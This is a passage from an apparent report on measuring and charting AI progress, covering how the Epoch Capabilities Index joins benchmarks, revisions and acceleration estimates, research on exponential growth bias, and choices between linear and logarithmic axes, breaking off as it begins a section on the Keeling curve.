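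4. Mark the break on the chart itself, because people copy charts without their footnotes. METR drew the old estimates in grey and the new ones in blue, with both colors on the three early models that it carried over. A line that runs through the break needs a label saying which values come from the old test.

5. State the ceiling before models reach it, and draw it on the chart. For an exam, that is 100% minus the share of faulty questions. For a time horizon, it is the longest task length at which the suite still has plenty of tasks that the best models fail. When a model goes past the ceiling, plot an arrow labeled "more than 16 hours" in place of a point.

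## Joining many benchmarks into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also relies on overlap between old and new tests, but it now joins 41 benchmarks at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper that Google DeepMind funded. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which left about four-fifths of the possible scores missing. Their formula is:

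score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here score(m, b) is the predicted score of model m on benchmark b, from 0 to 1. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The slope controls how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index's scale, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar ability, but over a much shorter range.

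### How one model links two tests

Suppose three models take two tests, and only model B takes both. Set both slopes to 1 and the easy test's difficulty to 0:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | not taken | −1 |
| B | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| C | not taken | 50% | 3 |

On this curve, a score of 27% means one unit below the test's difficulty and 73% means one unit above, so A is at −1 and B is at 1. B's 12% on the hard test puts it two units below that test's difficulty, so that test's difficulty is 3. C scored 50% on the hard test, so C is also at 3. C is therefore four units more capable than A, although they never took the same test.

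The link depends heavily on B's score on the hard test. If B had scored 18%, the test's difficulty would be about 2.5, and C's estimated capability would fall by half a unit even though C's own score hadn't changed. The estimates also depend on the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, its difficulty and C's capability would both be 2. Four scores aren't enough to determine which slope is right, so the real index needs many models with overlapping results.

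Ho and colleagues used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. They didn't include release dates or training compute, so the upward trend in capability comes from the scores alone. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version, which produces a range of plausible values for each model and benchmark.

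### Two fixed models and many moving ones

Benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores the same, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The paper set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The public index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one unit in the paper equal to about 24 points on the index.

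When Epoch AI adds scores or benchmarks, it estimates everything again, so a model's value can change even if nobody has retested it. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* has an early set of values, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* has a set from December 2025:

| Model | Early value | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 95.0 | 89.9 | −5.2 |
| Llama 2-7B | 98.4 | 94.5 | −3.9 |
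| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 125.8 | +0.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 134.9 | 140.4 | +5.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64K reasoning) | 139.2 | 141.6 | +2.4 |
| o3 (high) | 144.3 | 146.8 | +2.5 |

The December calculation included extra models from before 2023, which may partly explain the revisions. The anchor also changed slightly, from a score of 150 for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort in the early version to 150 for GPT-5 at high effort in the December version. The frontier rises about 14 points a year, so o3's revision equals about two months of progress and Kimi K2's nearly five.

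Because two models' values are fixed, new evidence about either can also stretch or shrink the whole scale. Suppose new tests show that the real gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 25% larger than Epoch AI estimated. Their values would stay at 130 and 150, so every other gap would shrink by a fifth. A newer model at 166 would drop to about 163, and the published growth rate would fall by 20%, even if the evidence about all the other models stayed the same.

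A reader of the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, asked how Epoch AI planned to rebase the index over time. Epoch AI replied that it would roughly try to keep the two fixed values as it added benchmarks. It now says it may revisit those values, so anyone who wants to use the index as a fixed record should save dated copies.

The index can outlast any single test, but it still needs a supply of tests that are hard for the best models. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores are between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored above 90% on every test would not get an index value.

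### Progress and time horizons

Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability had risen by 0.55 units a year since 2023, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's rise is about 13 points on the public scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Including earlier models lowered the estimate to 0.42 units a year, but the data from before 2023 are sparse.

They also used the scale to estimate how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. In three families of Llama models, capability rose by an average of 0.168 units each time training compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). At the frontier, capability rose by a further 0.297 units a year that extra compute did not explain. The yearly saving in compute is then:

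e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6-fold

This figure is very rough. The saving could be anything from none to 50-fold, depending on the Llama family used and on statistical error.

To give the units some meaning, the researchers compared them with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measurements and tested it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 C − 4.58)

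The fit was good (R² = 0.85), and better than the fits from most single benchmarks. But its estimates for individual models can be far off. It gives GPT-5 about 181 minutes and Claude Opus 4 about 43, whereas METR's estimates at the time were 137 and 86. The figure for Claude is probably low because METR's tasks are mostly software, and Claude models tend to do better on software than their general scores suggest.

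Long forecasts from this formula are much less reliable, because it is based on horizons of a few hours at most. Ho and colleagues extended the trend to 4.4 units by October 2028, which they converted to a horizon of 17 weeks. Putting 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. Their 17 weeks must therefore include nights and weekends, which readers of a headline could easily miss.

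The conversion has held up reasonably well so far. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. Its page on Alexander Barry, who leads its capability tracking, lists GPT-6 Astra as having the top score, 166, in September 2026. That is 16 points above GPT-5, or 3.2 doublings, which would raise METR's revised estimate of 214 minutes for GPT-5 to about 33 hours. METR's November figure for GPT-6 Astra is close, at about a working week, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

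### Did progress speed up in 2024?

A scale that spans many tests might reveal an acceleration that no single test lasts long enough to show. Ho and colleagues first tried this on simulated data. When progress doubled in speed, their method usually detected the change within two to three months. But it also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration. If one case in ten had a real acceleration and the method detected them all, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend the method only as a prompt to look for other evidence.

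On the real data, the method found that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This was a 1.95-fold increase, just below the threshold of 2. Epoch AI later analyzed 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025 and found that progress sped up from about 8 to 15 points a year. The 90% interval for the speedup was wide, from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, partly because only 17 models had set a new record.

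If reasoning models caused the turning point, its estimated date is oddly early. The interval for that date ends on 19 August 2024, but OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September. The method may explain this, because it joined two straight lines without allowing a jump between them. To fit a sudden jump in the data, the second line would have to start rising before the jump happened.

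Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible shapes for the trend, allowing for a jump, by fitting each to earlier models and checking its predictions for later ones. For ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. A fourth index, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

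ECI and time horizons together are weaker evidence of a general acceleration than two independent measures would be. They don't share tasks, since Epoch AI left METR's tests out of the index at launch, but both rely heavily on programming and problems with answers that software can check. Developers can use the same kind of problem for reinforcement learning, so progress may have sped up there without speeding up as much elsewhere. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may be less general than it appears.

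The METR and ECI trends may also share a measurement problem. METR's suite joins very short software tasks to much longer ones, and ECI joins old question-and-answer tests to newer reasoning tests. Later models' results on both depend mostly on the harder material. If the same gain in ability raises scores more on that material, and the statistics don't fully correct for this, both lines will bend upward at about the time models reach it. ECI's slopes are meant to correct for this, but they rely on the assumed curve and on enough overlap between benchmarks.

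WeirdML's straight line fits this explanation, because WeirdML is a single test and its scores don't have to be joined to those of other benchmarks. But the line could also be straight because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a bend. An acceleration in mathematics and programming seems likely, but the evidence for one across all abilities is much weaker.

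### Equal steps of what?

Epoch AI describes ECI as a linear scale, on which a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But the spacing comes from the curve the researchers chose. On a test with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and so does going from 73% to 88% or from 88% to 95%. Nobody has shown that these are equal gains in ability. The gains could be very unequal if the last few questions require a new kind of reasoning, or if they only require more care.

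Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted about as well as the S-shaped curve (R² of 0.868 compared with 0.864). This is reassuring about the index's ability to predict scores, but it doesn't settle the spacing between models, because we can't tell from the data which of two equally good fits has the right units. The order of the models is much more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

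People's impressions are also a poor check on the units. On the paper's scale, the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0, yet many people found the second less impressive. The estimate for GPT-3 may be wrong, since it rests on few scores. But Ho and colleagues also suggest that people had seen many more notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If that is the reason, people were comparing GPT-5 with models a few months old, and so missed most of the jump from GPT-4.

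A single number also hides differences between skills. Benchmarks tend to rank models similarly, and Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Some of that agreement is expected, because almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. The differences are easier to see among recent models. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

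The problem is worse when people are put on the same scale. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI's puzzles and close to chance on PhD-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore replaced the single capability with four. The four-capability version predicted held-out scores much better than a single-capability version, but the data could barely support it. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the calculation settled on one set of capabilities only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently.

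### Tests that follow the models

People design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, and they choose subjects that developers care about. Suppose models gain 20 points a year in coding and 5 in everything else. An index that weights the two equally rises 12.5 points a year. If new tests raise coding's weight to 90%, the index rises 18.5 points a year, nearly 50% faster, even though the models are improving at the same rate. ECI's weighting is more complicated, but it also depends on which tests exist.

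Ho and colleagues think the index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost every model still scores near the bottom, where the curve is flat.

When a random share of the benchmarks was dropped in each of 100 trials, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.43 to 0.64. So the result doesn't depend on a few unusual benchmarks. But this check can't detect a bias that most of the benchmarks share, because any random selection of them will have it too.

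Another worry is that developers train their models to do well on well-known tests. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which leading developers had reported scores with benchmarks on which none had. Models' estimated capability was only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two to three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, reporting a score is an imperfect sign of training for that benchmark, and a developer that trains heavily on coding problems may improve on coding tests it has never reported.

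Developers can also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects others from independent leaderboards, which report results whether they are good or bad. It also reports some evidence that developers of open models optimize for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models, so the index may understate how far open models trail closed ones.

### Turning a score into something familiar

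"GPT-6 Astra scored 166" tells most readers nothing. Epoch AI suggests translating an index value into expected scores on known tests. These are actual results from its early data, for school mathematics problems (GSM8K), a hard mathematics competition (OTIS Mock AIME) and research-style problems (FrontierMath, tiers 1–3):

| ECI | Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
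| 98 | Llama 2-7B | 17% | – | – |
| 112 | Mistral 7B | 54% | – | – |
| 126 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – |
| 130 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | – | 7% | 1% |
| 140 | o3-mini (high) | – | 77% | 11% |
| 150 | GPT-5 (medium) | – | 87% | 25% |

An ECI increase from 130 to 140 covers most of the competition test's score range but would barely change a FrontierMath score. Translating an ECI gap between two models into benchmark scores should therefore use a test on which both score somewhere in the middle. It should also allow for a wide margin of error. Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (without extended reasoning) both had an ECI of 138.07, but Grok 3 scored 56% on the competition test and Claude scored 36%.

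Another way to convey a gap in scores is to compare it with a familiar one. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and GPT-5 scores 150, a gap about two-thirds the size of the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The earlier gap is uncertain, since GPT-4's interval in December 2025 ran from 115 to 133. A newspaper could reasonably write that AI has advanced more than half as far since GPT-5 as it did from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and print a problem that GPT-6 Astra can solve and GPT-5 can't. Dividing 166 by 150 to claim that "AI is now 11% more capable" would be meaningless, because Epoch AI could have put the scale's zero anywhere.

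## Choosing the axis and the units

Training compute, time horizons and the world's stock of AI chips have all been growing by a roughly constant factor each year. People tend to underestimate how large such quantities will become, a mistake known as exponential growth bias. The size of the error depends partly on the chart maker's choices, such as the axis and whether the caption gives a growth rate or a doubling time.

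### How researchers measure the bias

Studies of how people estimate exponential growth usually give them a starting amount and a growth rate, ask them not to use a calculator, and compare their guesses with the right answer. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, told Swiss university students that 974 people in a country had an infectious disease and that the number was growing by 26% a day. The students' median guess for the number of cases after 30 days was 15,000, while the right answer was about a million.

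One formula for describing such errors, from Levy and Tasoff, treats a guess as a mixture of exponential and straight-line growth:

guess = α × x₀(1 + r)^t + (1 − α) × x₀(1 + rt)

Here x₀ is the starting amount, r the growth rate and t the number of days. α is 1 for someone with no bias and 0 for someone who expects the same increase every day. Straight-line growth would give about 8,600 cases, so the median guess has an α of less than 0.01. Another formula keeps the growth exponential but shortens the time. By that formula, the median student answered as if 12 days had passed. Neither formula is meant to describe how people arrive at their guesses.

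Research on the bias dates back to experiments by Wagenaar, Sagaria and Timmers in the 1970s. A published reappraisal has since identified serious flaws in a much-cited founding study, so later work is better evidence for the bias.

In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to guess the number of known coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. The guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 45.7%. People misjudged growth that had just happened, during a week when the news covered little else, which is closer to forgetting how far AI has come than a failed forecast would be.

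The bias gets worse as growth gets faster. For the doctoral dissertation *Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle (2018) asked each of 455 Americans what a $1 bank deposit would be worth after 20 and 40 years at one of six interest rates. At 10% a year, 61% guessed too low for 20 years and 79% for 40. At 50% a year, 98% guessed too low for 20 years and everyone did for 40. At that rate, the deposit would have grown to $3,325 in 20 years, and the median guess was off by $3,285. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, which is equivalent to an interest rate of 400%.

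People can know about the bias and still show it. Among the students who saw the 26% rate, 83% thought most of the others had guessed too low, but 90% had guessed too low themselves.

### One series on two axes

On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal ratios, so going from 5 minutes to 10 takes up as much room as going from 640 to 1,280. Suppose a time horizon doubles eight times, from 5 minutes to 1,280 (a little over 21 hours). The linear axis below starts at zero and the logarithmic one at 5 minutes:

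| Doublings so far | Time horizon | Height on a linear chart | Height on a logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 minutes | 0.4% | 0% |
| 2 | 20 minutes | 1.6% | 25% |
| 4 | 80 minutes | 6% | 50% |
| 6 | 320 minutes | 25% | 75% |
| 7 | 640 minutes | 50% | 88% |
| 8 | 1,280 minutes | 100% | 100% |

Steady exponential growth on a linear chart looks flat at first and then steep near the latest data, whenever you draw it. Someone looking at the linear chart will therefore probably conclude, mistakenly, that very little happened for years and that AI then suddenly took off. If you had drawn the same series when the horizon was 80 minutes, 80 minutes would have been at the top, 5 minutes would have been at 6% of the height, and the takeoff would have seemed to be happening then.

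On the logarithmic chart, the same series is a straight line. Readers can see that the growth rate has been constant and that the early years were as much a part of the growth as the recent ones. They may also find the chart dull, because the line rises by the same amount for the first doubling, which added five minutes, as for the last, which added more than ten hours.

The axis also changes how uncertainty looks. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. On a linear chart just tall enough to show that interval, the estimate sits at 18% of the height and the error bar covers nearly all of it. On a logarithmic chart, the bar extends 1.3 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above, which is easier to compare with the growth in the series.

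Logarithmic axes make sense only for quantities with a real zero, such as operations, hours, dollars or watts. The Epoch Capabilities Index, whose zero is arbitrary, belongs on a linear axis.

### Describing and predicting

Experiments disagree about which axis people read better, and one likely reason is that researchers asked different kinds of questions. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, tested this with 95 students in Vilnius, about half of them studying languages and half computer science. Each saw invented daily COVID-19 cases for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic on one of the two axes. The first three questions below are about describing the chart, and the fourth is about predicting:

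| Question | Correct with linear axis | Correct with logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| In which of two periods did Spain's daily cases rise more? | 95% | 42% |
| Did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic grow? | 93% | 54% |
| Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or like Finland's? | 60% | 96% |

The typical mistake on the first question was to read the logarithmic axis as if it were linear. The point for day 6 was about halfway between the labels for 100 and 1,000, which on a logarithmic axis means roughly 300, but many students answered 500. Computer science students made this mistake more often than language students (62% compared with 31%), though the difference was not statistically significant. A fifth question asked for the number of Czech cases on day 10, which was 640. Students guessed too low from the linear chart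 and too high from the logarithmic one.

Everyone then got a two-slide lesson. For the logarithmic chart, it explained that each main label was ten times the one below and that the marks in between were unevenly spaced. On the first question, correct answers rose from 35% to 89% among computer science students, but only from 50% to 58% among language students. On the second, they rose from 42% to 96% among computer science students and to 73% among language students. With the linear chart, correct answers to the fourth question rose from 61% to 93%.

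A few minutes of teaching seems to help a lot, at least with students who have some mathematics. But the charts in the second round also had more labels and gridlines, and no group answered the questions twice without the lesson, so the better labels may explain much of the improvement. That would help chart makers, who can add labels more easily than they can get the public to watch a lesson.

Other experiments only partly support the logarithmic axis's advantage for predictions. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of invented epidemics and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. With a logarithmic axis, forecasts were close to the truth for the slowest epidemic, which grew by an average of 31% a day. For the three fastest, the logarithmic axis was hardly better than a linear axis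 that fitted the data. Forecasts were worst with a linear axis that ran to 10,000 when the cases shown would have fitted below 1,000, as happens when a chart also includes a larger outbreak. Each new record on a linear chart of AI progress has the same effect, because it stretches the axis and makes earlier growth look flatter.

Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, found in two studies that people made larger forecasting errors with a logarithmic axis. In the first, 266 people forecast coronavirus cases in four real countries. In the second, 403 people forecast them for an invented country whose cases grew exactly exponentially. However, the analysis that Ryan and Evers had registered in advance found no significant difference. Their reason for changing it was sensible, since it left obvious outliers in the data, but the result is weaker evidence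 because it depends on that change. Across both axes, 77% of the forecasts in the first study and 72% in the second were too low, so neither axis came close to removing the bias toward low forecasts.

### Worry and policy views

*The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 US residents saw the country's COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020 on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. Participants also answered questions about their worry and policy views. Romano's team summarized the results in a blog post, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020). When asked in which of two weeks deaths had risen more, 84% of the linear group and 41% of the logarithmic group answered correctly. The regression results imply that about 92% of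 the linear group and 10% of the logarithmic group correctly answered a similar question about an invented infection.

Both groups also forecast the number of deaths a week later. The linear group's average forecast was 63,429 and the logarithmic group's was 71,250, but the actual number was 54,256. Both were too high because the epidemic was slowing, so this did not test how people forecast exponential growth.

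A reader called Geoffrey objected in the comments that all three questions tested the ability to judge change over a single week, which a linear chart makes easy. He also pointed out that the logarithmic chart had no labels between 10,000 and 100,000, the range containing the latest death counts. The researchers replied that they couldn't rule out that the logarithmic axis would do better with other questions or another version of the chart. Melnik-Leroy's experiment later showed that the choice of question affects the results.

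People who saw the linear chart were somewhat more worried about the health crisis, although the logarithmic group had predicted more deaths. Romano and colleagues suggest that the flattening logarithmic curve made the end of the crisis seem near. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues suggest that a logarithmic axis could stress how serious growth is, because it leads to higher forecasts. But these results suggest that higher forecasts don't guarantee more worry, which makes it harder to choose an axis for its effect on the public.

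The reported effects on policy views are much less convincing. After statistical adjustments, the linear group wanted nonessential businesses to stay closed about 15 days longer, but supported the closures less strongly. They also said they would wear masks less often, but were more supportive of a tax to pay for masks. Without the adjustments, none of these differences was significant, and the gap in reopening dates was about two days.

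The adjustments are a problem because they controlled for people's answers to the comprehension questions, which depended heavily on which chart they saw. Random assignment made the two groups alike, but someone who reads a logarithmic chart correctly is probably better with numbers than someone who reads a linear chart correctly. Comparing people with the same score therefore makes the groups different again.

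*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) reports a Canadian experiment that found no effect. It surveyed 2,500 people in early April 2020. A third saw a linear chart of Canadian cases, a third a logarithmic one and a third no chart. All three groups supported staying at home almost equally and expected to return to work at about the same time. Support was already so high (54% gave it 10 out of 10) that a chart could hardly have raised it, though it could have lowered it. People had also been seeing such charts for weeks.

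By contrast, Ryan and Evers' preprint, *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, reports that logarithmic charts made COVID-19 seem less dangerous and reduced support for action against it. Education weakened these effects without removing them. Together, the studies suggest that linear charts are, if anything, more alarming than logarithmic ones. They give little reason to expect that changing the axis will change what people want governments to do.

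### Doubling times instead of percentages

The wording of a growth rate has a clearer effect. Schonger and Sele split their 227 students into two groups and described the same epidemics to one group with daily growth rates and to the other with doubling times. They also asked how many cases the country would avoid by slowing the faster epidemic to the pace of the slower one. These were the median guesses:

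| Question | Told the growth rate | Told the doubling time | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days at 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | 5,000 | 15,000 | about 13,000 |
| Cases after 30 days at 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | 15,000 | 256,000 | about 1 million |
| Cases avoided by slowing from the faster rate to the slower | 8,600 | 82,000 | about 985,000 |

When growth was given as a doubling time, the share of students who guessed too low fell from 65% to 41% for the slower epidemic and from 90% to 67% for the faster one, probably because people can count doublings. Thirty days contain ten three-day doublings, which multiply a number by about 1,000. Few people can get the same answer in their heads by raising the daily growth factor, 1.26, to the power of 30.

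Doubling times helped less with the third question, where 87% of students still guessed too low. AI forecasts involve many comparisons of this kind because estimates of the time horizon's doubling time vary widely. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 11-fold in two years, and one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. A chart maker who shows two doubling times should therefore print the resulting values too. Schonger and Sele suggest that policymakers consider requiring final values as well as doubling times.

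They also recommend the rule of 72, which approximates the doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate. The rule works well for growth of 9% a day (72 / 9 = 8 days) but fails at the speeds common in AI. For fivefold annual growth, or 400%, it gives 0.18 years, about two months, when the true doubling time is just over five months. Converting AI growth rates therefore requires the exact formula, ln 2 / ln g, where g is the growth factor (5 in this example).

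Epoch AI often gives growth as a multiple, such as "5× per year", a format Schonger and Sele didn't test. Over whole years, a multiple may be as easy to use as a doubling time. Three years of fivefold growth gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, and seven doublings of about five months each, which also take about three years, give 128.

### Meikle's experiments on AI

None of these experiments was about AI, and people may misjudge growth in AI for other reasons. In a dissertation, Meikle tested two explanations: exponential growth bias and a reluctance to believe unwelcome conclusions.

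In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 Americans when computers or robots would be able to do various things, including four they had already done. The median answers for those four ranged from 2020 to 2030. An AI had beaten professional poker players that January, but the median guess for that was 2020, and 7% said it would never happen. These people underestimated AI, but they may have missed the news rather than misjudged a growth curve.

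Meikle predicted that the public would give later dates for human-level machine intelligence than AI experts, but a second study found the opposite. The public's median date for a 50% chance was 2040, compared with 2045 for the experts, and for a 90% chance it was 2055, compared with 2075. The experts had answered several years earlier and may have been too cautious, so this doesn't show that the public was right. But people who misjudge exponential growth in a bank account don't necessarily expect slow progress in AI. They may base their AI forecasts on films and headlines rather than on extending a curve.

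Another study tested whether people accept what follows from their own assumptions. Meikle asked 802 people how many times more intelligent humans were than computers, or the reverse, and then how fast computers were improving, with options from 1% to 250% a year. The survey software then calculated how the two would compare after 50 years. Someone who said humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and computers improved by 50% a year was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Half the participants saw the word "chimpanzees" instead of "humans" throughout.

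On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement with the result was 4.29 in the human version and 4.54 in the chimpanzee version. Among the 318 people who had chosen growth of 50% or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. Meikle concludes that people resist the idea of computers surpassing humans even when their own answers imply it.

The difference is real but small, and the average participant in both versions leaned slightly toward agreeing. Some resistance was also reasonable, because choosing 50% as the current rate doesn't commit anyone to expecting that rate to last 50 years, and "600,000 times more intelligent" may not mean anything. The chimpanzee version is supposed to control for such doubts, but people probably chose different starting ratios for chimpanzees, so the two groups weren't judging the same numbers.

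Two further studies tested the effect of consequences more directly. In the first, 639 people rated their agreement with forecasts for 2060. Agreement averaged 3.66 for forecasts that included a bad result such as mass unemployment, 4.15 for those with a good result and 4.16 for those with neither. In the second, 909 people also found good consequences more believable than bad ones, but faster growth did not significantly widen the gap. Wishful thinking and exponential growth bias may both affect people's judgments, but Meikle found no evidence that they make each other worse.

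*Unaware and Unaccepting*, by Meikle and Bonner, later reported two experiments on the same theme. The University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* (2024) describes similar results, with people underestimating AI and rejecting unwelcome implications of growth rates they had predicted themselves. The article also contains an unintended example of the bias, giving the value of a penny doubled 64 times as more than $184 billion. The correct value is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

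Better axes and units can help readers who misjudge the arithmetic, but they will do less for readers who follow it and dislike the answer. As far as these accounts describe them, Meikle's experiments didn't include a trend chart, so they don't measure how much of the problem a chart would fix.

### The temptation to extend a straight line

Logarithmic charts can help with predictions because exponential growth appears on them as a straight line, which almost anyone can extend with a ruler. Their main danger is that extending the line is so easy. Schonger and Sele point out that most exponential processes eventually reach a limit, and that an S-shaped logistic curve may describe them better in the long run. The early part of a logistic curve is also nearly straight on a logarithmic axis, so it is hard to tell from the chart that growth will slow.

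Take an invented quantity that has doubled about eight times and has now reached a tenth of its limit. Its growth rate has slowed by only about 10%, which ordinary measurement error would hide. With time counted in doublings at the original pace, the straight line and the logistic curve continue like this:

| Time from now | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% of the limit | 10% |
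| 1 doubling | 20% | 18% |
| 3 doublings | 80% | 47% |
| 6 doublings | 640% | 88% |

Extending the line by one doubling gives a nearly correct forecast, but extending it by six gives one that is off by a factor of seven, after a long record of apparent success. For AI, the possible limits depend on the series. Training runs need chips and time, and a time horizon can rise only while people keep finding longer tasks to test. A trend can also bend upward, as time horizons did, so the line isn't a safe maximum.

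Smooth data may make overconfidence worse. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite work by Ciccione and colleagues in which people overestimated growth on a logarithmic chart when the points lay on a perfect curve, but not when they were scattered. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues also used perfectly smooth curves, and students overestimated growth on their logarithmic chart. A published AI chart that shows a clean trend line without the individual models could mislead people in the same way.

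### A recommended set of choices

1. For a record covering many doublings, make the main chart logarithmic and put a smaller linear chart of the same data beside it. The linear chart is for questions about amounts and the logarithmic one for questions about pace, as the Vilnius results suggest. This pairing is a reasonable guess, because none of these experiments tested it. Romano and colleagues considered showing a group both charts but decided to keep their two groups larger.

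2. Label the logarithmic axis at familiar values, such as 1 minute, 15 minutes, 1 hour, 8 hours and a 40-hour week, with gridlines at each doubling and a note that each line is twice the one below. The students who read 300 as 500 had no label between 100 and 1,000. The improvement after the lesson supports the labels and the note together, but not either one alone.

3. State growth as a doubling time, with the first and last values in ordinary units: "doubled about every seven months, from 5 minutes to 21 hours". The evidence for doubling times over percentages is the strongest in this list, because the differences were large and came from random assignment, although the participants were all students.

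4. If there is room only for a linear chart, give the early years their own panel with their own axis. Hutzler and colleagues got the worst forecasts when the axis was far too tall for the data. For an audience that only needs to know whether AI can do a particular task, a yes-or-no display avoids the choice of axis altogether.

5. Show every model as a separate point and end the solid line at the last measurement. If a forecast is necessary, draw it as a dashed band that covers the plausible doubling times, extend it by only one or two doublings, and write beside it what would have to continue, such as the supply of chips. The case for a short extension is mostly arithmetic, and the evidence for showing scattered points is indirect.

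## Keeping a series going for decades: the carbon dioxide and temperature records

A chart only works as a reference point if someone keeps adding to it. No AI series is old enough to show how people manage that for decades, but two climate records are. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii by one calibrated method since 1958, producing the record known as the Keeling curve. The global temperature record combines readings from thousands of thermometers that people have moved, replaced and read at different times of day since the nineteenth century. AI benchmark series are much more like the temperature record.

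### One gas, one method

Charles David Keeling came to the subject by accident. As a young researcher at Caltech in the 1950s he was studying carbon in river water, which required him to measure carbon dioxide in the air as well. Wherever he sampled far from cities and forests, he got almost the same value, about 310 parts per million (ppm). Sundquist and Keeling (2009), in *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record*, explain that older chemical methods were too inaccurate to reveal this. (The second author is Ralph Keeling, Charles's son, who took over the program.)

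Keeling's method was to dry the air, separate out the carbon dioxide and measure its pressure in a fixed volume, which gives the amount directly. This was too slow for continuous use. At Mauna Loa he installed an infrared analyzer, which compares the air with bottled gas of known concentration. The record could then be only as good as the bottles, so Keeling set up a chain of comparisons leading back to the direct method:

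| Gas | Compared with | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
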